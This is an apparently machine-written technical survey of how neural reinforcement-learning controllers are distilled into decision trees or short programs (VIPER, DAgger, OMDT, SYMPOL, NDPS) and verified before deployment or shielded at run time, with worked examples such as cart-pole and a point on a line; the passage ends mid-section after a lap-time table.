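# Decision-tree and program controllers learned by imitation: verification before deployment and runtime shielding

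## Controllers, neural oracles and decision trees

A controller is a rule that reads the current state of a system and chooses the next action, such as how hard to brake or how much current to send to a motor. Engineers have long derived such rules by hand from equations of motion. Reinforcement learning replaces the derivation with trial and error. A learning algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and adjusts the controller, usually a neural network, until the score is high.

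Proving that the resulting network will never do something dangerous is much harder than training it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) called the task "typically very inefficient if not infeasible" because deep networks are so complex. Tools have since improved, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that methods which trace whole sets of states through a network have succeeded mostly in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

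Researchers have found two ways to avoid the difficulty. One is to train a decision tree or a short program to imitate the network, prove that the imitation is safe, and run it in place of the network. The other is to keep the network as the controller and add a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. Both use a few ideas from reinforcement learning and formal verification.

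### Policies, rewards and values

The state of a system is a description detailed enough to determine what can happen next, given an action. For a cart on a track, position and velocity are enough. A transition is one step from a state s to a next state s′ under an action a. It may be deterministic, with s′ = f(s, a) for some function f, or random, with a probability P(s, a, s′) for each possible next state. A policy π maps each state to an action. Control theorists call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Here, "policy" and "controller" are interchangeable. The policy and the environment form a closed loop because each action affects the next state, which is the policy's next input.

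At each step the environment also issues a reward, a number r that scores the step. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 15 steps away contributes about 0.86 to the return. For a task of fixed length, γ can be 1. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes expected return.

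Two functions summarise how well a policy does. The value function V gives the expected return from a state if the policy chooses every action. The action-value function Q gives the expected return if some particular action a comes first and the policy chooses everything after that. For a task of T steps in which the reward depends on the state alone, Bastani and colleagues write them as

Vₜ(s) = R(s) + Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

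Qₜ(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

where the sums run over all next states s′ and the value at time T is zero. The two lines differ only in the action taken now. So V minus Q is the price of a single departure from the policy, and that price varies enormously between states. An imitator can afford mistakes where the price is near zero and cannot afford them where it is high.

The policy to be imitated is called the oracle. It is usually a trained neural network, and the learner can query it for an action in any state. Imitation algorithms such as DAgger and VIPER collect these actions and fit a simpler policy to them.

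### A tree that balances a pole

Cart-pole is the standard small example in this literature. A free joint attaches a pole to a cart, and the controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a version whose state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value within 0.05 of zero. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500.

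A decision-tree policy chooses its action by a series of threshold tests on the state, each of which leads to another test or to a leaf that names the action. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, give one for cart-pole with only three leaves. Write θ for the pole's angle in radians, negative when it leans left, and ω for its angular velocity:

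```
if θ ≤ −0.014:         push left
else if ω ≤ −0.201:    push left
else:                  push right
```

Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right, at θ = 0.01, but is swinging left at ω = −0.3. The angle test fails, the velocity test succeeds, and the cart moves left to get under the falling pole. The loop repeats these tests every 0.02 time units.

Schilling and colleagues obtained these thresholds by training a neural network on the task, using VIPER to make a tree that imitates it, and pruning the redundant nodes. The pruned tree is short enough to check by eye for oddities. One is that it doesn't use the cart's position, so it doesn't respond when the cart nears the end of a track. Whether that matters depends on the definition of "safe". Schilling and colleagues required only that the angle stay within 0.06 radians of upright, about 3.4 degrees, and a proof of that requirement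 doesn't establish where the cart ends up.

A decision tree can assign opposite actions to two nearly identical states if they fall on different sides of a threshold. Schilling (2023), in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, notes that neural networks produce infinitely many possible actions that vary continuously, while trees produce a few actions with jumps between them. Verification tools for networks exploit this continuity, so they do not work on trees without modification.

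A decision tree is one kind of programmatic policy, a policy written as a short program in a restricted language. Other kinds allow arithmetic on the state, such as computing a push whose strength is proportional to the angle.

### A point on a line

Even cart-pole is too intricate to verify by hand, but a simpler system shows the same ideas. A point at position x on a line moves 0.1 left or right at each step. It starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and any state with |x| above 0.5 is unsafe. The policy is a tree with a single test, which moves the point right if x is at most 0 and left otherwise. Every step in a safe state earns a reward of 1, and a point that has become unsafe earns nothing from then on.

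Two mistakes can count equally in the rate of disagreement with the tree but affect the return differently. In a task of 10 steps starting at x = 0.1, the tree moves left and gets a return of 10. If the point moves right once, to 0.2, the tree brings it back and the return is still 10. Starting at x = 0.5, the tree also gets 10, but one move to the right takes the point to 0.6 and the return drops to 1.

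A safety property is a requirement that the system never enters a bad state. Let S₀ be the set of starting states and n the horizon, the number of steps that the guarantee covers. The property holds if the state sₜ is safe for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n. Whether a policy is safe can depend on the horizon. For example, the policy "always right" starting from 0.2 reaches 0.5 after three steps, which is still allowed, and 0.6 after four, which is not. It is therefore provably safe at horizon 3 but unsafe at horizon 4.

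To establish the property one can follow all the starting states at once. The states that the closed loop can occupy after i + 1 steps are

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

and the reachable set is the union of all these sets. For the one-test tree, the starting interval from −0.2 to 0.2 shrinks after one step to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and no later state falls outside that. The reachable set therefore stays well clear of 0.5.

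With realistic dynamics, the exact reachable sets have awkward shapes, so verifiers replace them with simpler, somewhat larger sets, such as boxes. A set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others is called an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe, but if it does contain one, the system may still be safe. For the point on a line, a verifier that ignored which action goes with which side of zero would allow both actions everywhere. Its interval would grow by 0.1 at each end per step, to ±0.6 after four steps, and it would report a danger that does not exist. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry for its own verifier of tree policies, where a safe verdict is always a proof but an unsafe verdict may be inaccurate.

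Following the sets step by step yields a guarantee only as far as the steps go. An inductive invariant removes the limit. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- the closed loop never leaves it, so that one step from any state in the set lands in the set again.

The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 meets all three for the one-test tree. A point in either half moves to somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Since no single step leaves the interval, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 also works and would cover more starting states. Under "always right" no inductive invariant exists, because a set that contains 0.2 and is closed under moves to the right must also contain 0.6.

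Checking such conditions by hand quickly becomes impractical, so an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does it instead. The solver takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and decides whether any values of the variables make the formula true. It proves a condition by searching for values that violate it and finding that none exist. For the third condition, it searches for numbers x and x′ such that x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, x′ follows from x by the tree's rule, and x′ lies outside that interval. No such numbers exist, so the condition holds. When the solver does find values, they form a counterexample, a concrete state or run for which the property fails. For example, when checking whether "always right" can be unsafe after four steps, the solver might return a start at x = 0.15, which ends at 0.55.

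Bastani and colleagues verify their trees by showing that the negation of the safety property has no solution. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes two ways to verify behavior over many steps. One unrolls the whole horizon into a single formula. The other computes reachable sets a few steps at a time, which is often more tractable, but errors carry over from one stage to the next and can make the sets too large.

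### Testing, proof and checks at run time

Most engineers would begin by running the controller many times from random starts and counting the failures. This requires only a simulator or the real machine. A failure in a faithful simulator is conclusive, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence. Manganaris and colleagues make the same point about falsification, the deliberate search for failing runs, which guarantees nothing when it finds no counterexample.

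König and colleagues selected six tree-based cart-pole policies with near-perfect returns and tried to verify each for 200 steps, but none passed. Some of those verdicts could have been false alarms, so they also looked for real failures and found them in two of the trees. In one tree, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a violation, so a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of encountering a failure. Cart-pole's reward does reflect failure, since every step counts until the policy fails, but failures this rare barely change the average return over sampled starts.

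A proof made before deployment covers every starting state in the chosen set, including the 12 in 100 million. This work happens once, offline, and the controller then runs without supervision. The proof applies only to one fixed policy and a mathematical model of the environment, so it does not cover a retrained policy. If the model is wrong, the proof still holds for the model but may not hold for the real system.

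The remaining option is to check every step while the system runs. The simplest run-time monitors only detect trouble and halt the policy so that a person can step in. A shield also substitutes a safe action. Suppose a neural network controls the point on a line, and at x = 0.45 it proposes to move right. A shield computes that the point would land at 0.55, rejects the proposal and moves it left to 0.35. The shield checks only the proposed action, not how the network produced it, so the size of the network does not matter. Looking one step ahead is enough here only because the point has no momentum. With a fast cart, failure can become unavoidable several steps before anything unsafe happens, so a shield must intervene earlier. As König and colleagues put it, shielding shifts the verification problem to the shield, which must itself be provably safe and must stay in place for as long as the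 system runs.

### Where the two answers part

The guarantee from imitate-and-prove covers a substitute for the network, while the guarantee from shielding covers the network's actions after correction. Some methods combine the two by having a verified program take over whenever the network proposes risky actions. The choice between these designs depends on three questions.

Both approaches can reduce performance. A tree may control less well than the oracle it imitates, a loss called the distillation gap. A shielded network keeps its skill in principle, but each override replaces the action its training favored, and a conservative shield may override often.

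The proofs are also limited in how many steps they cover, which starting states they include, and how many state variables the system can have. Verifying a three-leaf tree on a system with four variables is much easier than verifying a controller for a walking robot. Shields have a similar limitation, since someone has to work out which states still allow an escape.

The proof depends on an accurate model of the environment. Every calculation about the point on a line assumed a step of exactly 0.1. If a steady wind, absent from the model, adds 0.15 to the right at each step, the tree's moves to the left each carry the point 0.05 to the right, and from 0.2 it passes the limit on the seventh step. The proof does not cover this failure because it assumes there is no wind, and a shield that relied on the same model would have allowed every one of those moves.

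## Training a decision tree to imitate a neural network

A neural network that already controls a system well can provide the training data for a decision tree. The simplest method, called behavioural cloning, is to run the network, record every state it encounters and the action it takes there, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. Fast algorithms for fitting trees to labelled data have existed for decades, but a tree can predict the network's actions almost perfectly and still control the system badly.

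### Why copying the oracle's own runs fails

Supervised learning assumes that future examples will resemble the training examples. A controller violates this assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose a tree trained to copy a cart-pole network makes one wrong push, and the pole leans further than it ever did under the network. The training data contains no state like this, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess. It is then likely to make a second mistake, which tilts the pole even further.

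Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much a copy's mistakes can add to its total penalty. Let ε be the probability that the copy disagrees with the oracle in a state drawn from the oracle's own runs, and let each of T steps carry a penalty between 0 and 1. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the oracle's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can affect. With T = 100 and one disagreement per thousand states, the excess can reach 10. If every mistake affected only its own step, the excess could reach only 0.1. On some tasks, the excess does grow with the square of T.

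More recordings of the oracle do not help. Ross and colleagues used a human's driving to train a simple linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps to the training data left the number of falls per lap about the same, because the human's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of how to get free.

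### How DAgger repairs the data

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) so that the training data would include states the learner reaches through its own mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. In the first round, the oracle controls the system and a learner trains on the recorded pairs of states and actions. In every later round, the learner controls the system, and the oracle supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner visits. The new pairs are added to all the earlier ones, and the next learner trains on the whole collection.

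Querying the oracle for labels in each round works well when the oracle is a neural network, since each label takes one evaluation of the network. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, the kart in the racing game no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, performance improved slightly more when the oracle took some of the actions in the early rounds, with a probability that halved each round. Mario then covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage instead of 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. When the oracle took none of the actions, the first few datasets contained many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

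DAgger's guarantee depends on how expensive a single mistake can be. Let u be the largest amount that one departure from the oracle can cost if the oracle makes every later decision. For the point on a line with 10 steps, u is 9, since a wrong move at x = 0.5 cuts the return from 10 to 1. Let ε now be the lowest average rate of disagreement that any policy in the learner's class achieves over the states visited in all rounds. Some policy produced along the way then satisfies

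oracle's return − learner's return ≤ u · T · ε + a term that does not grow with T.

When the oracle can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only linearly with T. But if a single mistake can lose all the remaining reward, as when the pole falls, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

### VIPER line by line

DAgger treats every disagreement alike, although a trained oracle often comes with a Q-function that prices them. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) to use those prices. They wanted small trees because they meant to prove things about them. In outline, the algorithm is:

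```
1  D ← empty;  policy 0 ← the oracle
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      run policy i−1 for M episodes, and pair each
       visited state with the oracle's action there
4      add the new pairs to D
5      D′ ← random draw from D, with probability
       proportional to V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)
6      policy i ← decision tree fitted to D′ by CART
7  return the best of policies 1 to N in validation
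```

Lines 1 to 4 are the DAgger algorithm. The oracle chooses the actions in the first round and a tree chooses them in each later round, but the oracle labels the data in every round. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

The new part is line 5, which weights each state s by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), the most value that one wrong action in s can lose. Suppose the two actions in a state have values 200 and 199. The oracle picks the better one, so V(s) is 200 and the weight is 1. In a second state, the values are 200 and 10, so the weight is 190. If both states occur once in D, the second appears about 190 times as often as the first in D′.

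Some reinforcement learning methods train a network that outputs action probabilities but no Q-function. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. A state gets a high weight if the network almost never takes some action there, so the network's confidence serves as a proxy for how harmful a mistake would be.

Line 6 trains a tree on the resampled data using CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every state variable and many thresholds, and keeps the test that best separates the action labels. The test splits the data into two groups, and CART repeats the process within each. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share of the group. A group with 90 lefts and 10 rights scores 0.18, and an even mixture scores 0.5. Since the state with weight 190 fills many rows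 of D′, a test that puts it on the wrong side makes a group much less pure. On average, resampling has the same effect as multiplying each error by its weight, and it requires no change to CART's code.

Line 7 is needed because the last tree may not be the best. Another round of data can change a test near the root, and with it the action in many states. DAgger's guarantee likewise applies to the best policy in the sequence, not the last one.

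### What the bounds promise

Bastani and colleagues first analysed Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm for learners other than trees. It runs DAgger but multiplies each disagreement by the weight from line 5. If ε_Q is the lowest average weighted loss within the learner's class, the guarantee becomes

oracle's return − learner's return ≤ T · ε_Q + a term that grows at most logarithmically.

Q-DAgger's bound omits the factor u because the weights inside ε_Q already account for how much each mistake reduces the return. Suppose that T is 100, that a mistake in any of a few critical states reduces the return by 100, and that the learner errs in 2% of states, all with weight 1. DAgger's bound on the lost return is 100 × 100 × 0.02 = 200, which is useless if the maximum return is 100. Q-DAgger's bound is 100 × 0.02 = 2.

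A small task in the paper shows that a policy that imitates the oracle more closely can receive less reward. For T = 30, the task is a corridor with positions numbered from −9 to 9, and every run starts at 0. Taking the action "down" at −8 leads to a reward of 30. Reaching the right-hand end, at 9, gives a reward of 30 − α, or 29.5 for α = 0.5. There are no other rewards, and a run ends after either reward or a step off the left end. The oracle moves left to −8 and then takes "down".

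The learner can choose between two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the oracle from 0 to −7 but misses the turn at −8, so it earns a reward of 0. "Always right" earns 29.5, although it disagrees with the oracle at all nine positions from 0 to 8. Plain imitation minimizes the number of disagreements, so it selects "always left", which has only one, despite its lower reward.

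The loss can instead measure how much return each departure from the oracle gives up, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)). The turn missed by the always-left policy has a loss of 30. The always-right policy's first eight steps have zero loss, since the oracle would still have time to walk back for the larger reward, and its step from 8 to 9 has a loss of 0.5. Averaged over 30 steps, the losses are 1 for always left and about 0.017 for always right, which ranks the two policies correctly. The average loss multiplied by T always equals the gap in return between the oracle and the policy.

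The example supports weighting each error by its exact loss better than it supports the weight in line 5, which assumes the worst action. In this corridor, an unavailable action, such as "down" at position 0, ends the run with zero reward. The lowest Q is therefore 0, and the weight is 30, at every position where either policy departs from the oracle. Because the weights are equal, the comparison is again one error against nine, and the "always left" policy wins. This problem does not arise with only two actions, as in cart-pole, because the only wrong action is also the worst.

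Neither guarantee covers VIPER itself. Both require a loss that is convex in the learner's parameters, which roughly means it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Under that condition, refitting to all the data each round provably converges. Decision trees have no such loss, and Bastani and colleagues present VIPER as a heuristic modelled on the algorithm they could analyse. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of T times the square of the largest weight. If T and the largest weight are both 100, that is on the order of 100 million rounds, and they ran 80. The theory gives a reason to use the weights, but the evidence that VIPER works is experimental.

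### Tree sizes in the 2018 experiments

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, representing the state as a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of pixels. VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger with unweighted errors needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459, and for a score of 0, they needed 31 and 127. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy on critical states. This is plausible because many paddle moves make no difference while the ball is far away, and an unweighted learner still adds nodes to copy them.

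On cart-pole, a tree with a single test and two leaves achieved the maximum return of 200. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy without a teacher, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 training runs. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree achieved a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. This distillation gap of 4% is small, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read.

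### Slanted boundaries and teams of trees

Some successors kept the imitation scheme but changed the kind of tree. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. A rule such as "push left if angle plus angular velocity is below zero" has a slanted boundary, which such a tree can only approximate with a staircase of tests. *MoËT* (2019) uses several trees and a gating function, a simple linear model that sets each tree's weight in each region of the state space, and the borders between these regions can slant. A stricter variant uses only one tree for each decision, so the decision still reduces to a set of logical rules.

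*MoËT* reports better results than VIPER, the earlier tree-based technique. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged the gain too small to justify the more complicated policy.

Milani and colleagues worked on systems with several agents, where one tree's mistakes depend on what the other trees do. Their first algorithm, IVIPER, applies VIPER to each agent in turn and treats the other agents, which their networks still control, as part of the environment. This is adequate for replacing one agent, but trees trained separately may coordinate badly. Their second algorithm, MAVIPER, grows the team's trees together, one level at a time. It predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do in each recorded state and discards states where too few of them would act correctly. It also computes the weights as an average over the other agents' possible actions.

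With trees at most six levels deep, a single MAVIPER agent among neural teammates kept at least 75% of the networks' performance in all three test environments. The benefit of joint training appeared when trees controlled a whole team. In one game, two defenders had to cover two targets to hide which was the real one. Each MAVIPER defender mostly based its tests on a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one. For the lone adversary in that game, plain behavioural cloning did about as well as either algorithm, probably because the task was simple enough for all three methods.

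### When the tree is too small for the oracle

All these methods assume that a good policy resembles the oracle. A tree with no size limit can copy almost any policy, but a size-limited tree may perform better with an entirely different policy than by imitating the oracle.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task designed to show that imitating a good policy can produce a poor shallow tree. A vehicle travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit than the other two, which contain potholes that each reduce the return by 5. A good unrestricted policy weaves between the pothole lanes, but a tree needs many threshold tests on the position to do this. A shallow tree cannot weave accurately, so it should stay in the first lane, for a return of about 45. VIPER's shallow trees instead imitated the weaving and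 hit potholes.

The alternative in that paper, CUSTARD, builds the tree into the task. It adds actions that test one variable against a threshold, at a small penalty, and gives the policy only the bounds established by the tests so far, not the actual state. Any policy for this modified task is a decision tree for the original one, so an ordinary network can learn it. Without a depth limit, CUSTARD's best variant scored 49.18 on the road task, and VIPER scored about 46.3. On a production-planning task both were optimal, but CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of 3.9, compared with 5.7 or 6 for VIPER's, depending on the oracle. Later authors object that the modified task is much harder to learn and that the method has worked only on very simple problems.

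Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed the best possible small tree, which allows a sharper comparison. Their method, OMDT, expresses the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Zero-or-one variables record which test each node uses and which action each leaf assigns. Others record how often the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints make these frequencies consistent with the environment's transition probabilities and set the frequency of any action the tree doesn't choose to zero. The solver maximizes total reward and tracks an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could earn. When the reward of the best tree found reaches this limit, the solver has proved that tree optimal.

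Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal oracle with exact Q-values, so the results cannot be due to a poor teacher. Both methods produced trees of depth three, with at most eight leaves. Returns in the table are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of the best policy with no size limit.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
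| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did better than VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. Vos and Verwer use the larger frozen lake, a grid where the agent slips at random and must avoid holes, to explain the gap. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid. VIPER's tree used so many leaves to imitate the policy there that it had too few left to avoid the holes on the left, although the agent rarely reached the right-hand part under the tree's control. DAgger's loop reduces this waste but doesn't remove it, because the states from the oracle's first runs stay in the dataset.

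However, imitation does not explain the gap in every row. In XOR, the right action depends on two variables jointly, and neither is informative alone. CART picks one test at a time, so a first split on either variable appears to give no benefit. OMDT's perfect score shows that a tree of depth three can represent the optimal policy. The gap in XOR therefore comes from the greedy tree learner, and a better one inside VIPER might close it.

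OMDT takes a lot of computation. It proved optimality on 7 of the 13 tasks within two hours, and on tic-tac-toe it was still far behind VIPER at the time limit. It also needs a complete table of states and transition probabilities, while VIPER needs only a simulator and an oracle. Cart-pole has a continuous state, so building such a table requires first dividing the state space into cells.

### Finding trees without an oracle

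*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) describes a program that enumerates small trees, runs them in a simulator and keeps the best, so it needs neither an oracle nor a table. A tree shape with n tests, each chosen from P candidates, and A possible actions at each leaf gives up to Pⁿ · Aⁿ⁺¹ trees, so the method depends on skipping most of them.

The search skips a tree when an earlier run already shows what would happen. Suppose a tree tests whether a variable is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any action, so the search moves on to 3. For cart-pole with two levels of tests and one starting state, this cut the number of trees from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from about 3 seconds to 0.2. With a hundred starting states, the search took 1.3 seconds.

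The tree is provably the best only among those with thresholds on the chosen grid, only for the starting states in the simulation, and only if the system is deterministic. Running time grows exponentially with tree size. Demirović and colleagues did not compare their method with VIPER, arguing that no other method works under the same conditions, so it remains unclear how much guaranteeing the best tree improves the return.

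*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a tree by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. A threshold test outputs 0 or 1, and a small change in the threshold usually leaves that output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. SYMPOL therefore passes the difference between the variable and the threshold through a smooth S-shaped curve and rounds the result. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.525, which rounds to 1, and the tree acts on the 1. When computing the gradient, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, about 0.25 at that point, so training can still adjust the threshold. SYMPOL uses the same technique to select which variable each node tests.

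The tree replaces the policy network in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A full neural network estimates the value function, but it is needed only during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) stresses that the learning algorithm needs no modification. Training is less stable than for a network because a change near the root sends many states down different branches. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more and more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount.

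Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a network by a simplified version of VIPER. They found that this version performs about as well as the original when trees are small. SYMPOL scored 500 on cart-pole, while the distilled trees scored 446 or 476, depending on their depth. On a pendulum task, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, SYMPOL scored −323 and the distilled trees −1,251 or −854. Distilled trees did slightly better on a continuous version of mountain car, as did the deeper ones on acrobot. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, and the distilled ones 60 or 292. Each score is an average over 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

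SYMPOL trains the same tree that it deploys, so, as the paper says, no information is lost in a conversion step. But a small tree can still be inadequate for the task and perform much worse than a network, even when it is trained directly. On lunar lander, a task of landing a spacecraft gently, SYMPOL scored −57 and the distilled trees scored −197 and −150, while the network scored 241.

### Growing a large tree and cutting it back

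A tree meant for verification can be as large as a solver can handle, even if a person couldn't read it, so one may distil a large tree first and prune it afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves. On one version of lunar lander, their unpruned tree scored 233, more than its teacher's 149. On a version with continuous thrust, it scored 236 and the teacher 262.

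Ringer and Tokic then tried several ways of removing nodes. The method that worked best on most tasks counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes in batches, and reverses any removal that lowers the return too far. On continuous lunar lander, the return fell to about 140 at 116 leaves but recovered to 206 at 32 leaves. These returns are noisy, with standard deviations of about 90 to 165. Still, 32 leaves is close to the size of an average SYMPOL tree, and the result suggests that imitation followed by pruning can find small trees that direct training misses. This needs a direct test, because the SYMPOL paper used a different version of the task and Ringer and Tokic did not compare their method with VIPER.

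Pruning by visits can make the controller less safe. A branch that handles a rare emergency gets few visits, and removing it may barely change the average return. VIPER's weights are meant to protect such branches. A return threshold is a weak substitute because, like random testing, it misses rare failures.

Locomotion remains difficult for trees. On half-cheetah, the 1,024-leaf tree scored 5,023 and its teacher 8,898, and on a walking task the figures were 1,815 and 3,917. VIPER's half-cheetah tree came within 4% of its oracle, but that oracle scored less than half as much as the 2026 teacher, and the tree was almost five times as large. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree scored higher than VIPER's in absolute terms, although the benchmark may have changed between the two studies.

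Part of the problem is probably that a tree whose leaves each name a fixed action can only approximate a smoothly varying force in steps, and finer steps need more leaves. Bastani and colleagues avoided this in one cart-pole experiment by putting a linear function of the state in each leaf. A tree with a single test then scored the full 200 with continuous forces.

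## Projecting neural policies into a class of programs

A tree with a formula in each leaf is already a small program. Richer programs can produce smoothly varying forces in a few lines of code, but they are harder to train. Reinforcement learning usually improves a network by policy gradient, which estimates how the expected return would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that raises the return. This method can sometimes adjust a program's constants, but it cannot change the program's structure, because replacing a test on engine speed with a test on track position, or adding a second branch, cannot be done in small steps.

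Searching directly for a program with a high return is also difficult, because one small edit may change nothing and another may make a car crash. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) ran such a search for twelve hours on each of two tracks in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. It found a slow program for the easier track and none that could finish the harder one. The search did much better when it imitated a trained network.

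### A language for controllers

The search needs a language small enough to explore. In the one used by Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, a policy has one of four forms:

- a fixed action;
- an operation, such as addition, on the outputs of other policies;
- "if b then one policy, else another", where b is a condition on the state;
- a call to a library controller with adjustable constants.

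A decision tree with fixed actions in its leaves uses only the first and third forms. The library brings in engineering knowledge, above all the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard design for holding a sensor reading near a target. If the error is the target minus the reading, the controller outputs

action = θ_P · (latest error) + θ_I · (sum of recent errors) + θ_D · (latest change in error)

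The proportional term pushes harder the further the reading is from the target. The integral term grows when a small error persists. The derivative term resists rapid change, which reduces overshoot.

One of the learned programs controls a car's accelerator. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors, which measure the car's position relative to the centre line and the engine speed. If the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, the program uses a PID controller to bring the engine speed to 0.45. Otherwise, it uses a PID controller with the same coefficients (3.54, 0.03 and 53.39) to bring the engine speed to 0.39. The test therefore only lowers the target engine speed when the car drifts from the centre line.

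Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.40 and the integral term sums five readings. Near the centre line, the latest error is 0.05 and the sum is 0.25, so the output is about 0.18 and the car accelerates gently. Away from the centre line, the same readings give an output of about −0.04. If the speed near the centre line had just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the derivative term would contribute −0.53 and outweigh the other two, so the controller eases off the accelerator well before the engine reaches its target. Since the output depends on earlier readings, the state of the closed loop must include them.

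A person also writes a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search can consider. For TORCS, the sketch allowed PID controllers and if-then-else tests that switch between them, and the search filled in the tests and constants. Without this sketch, the search in the 2018 experiments found no program that could complete a lap, so its success depended on someone knowing that PID controllers suit cars.

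### A single projection from a trained network

The 2018 algorithm, NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search), is a projection: it looks for the program closest to a given network. It first trains the network with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. The network drives a lap while NDPS records the sensor histories. NDPS then enumerates program templates, which have blanks for the constants, and gives priority to short ones. It fills the blanks by Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. The quantity to minimize is

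d = Σ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

where the sum runs over the recorded histories h. From the closest programs, NDPS picks the one with the highest reward as its starting point. In each later round, NDPS adds a lap driven by the current program and labelled by the network, as in DAgger, and selects the closest program among those with a similar structure. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

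Distance is an easier target than reward because it is measured separately for each action, while the reward for a lap combines the effects of a long series of actions. Without the laps driven by the program itself, the search again found no program that could complete a lap.

| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.3 | 1:49.7 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.6 | 2:38.9 |
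| NDPS program without branches | 1:01.6 | 2:45.1 |
| Program found without an oracle | 2:07.1 | none |

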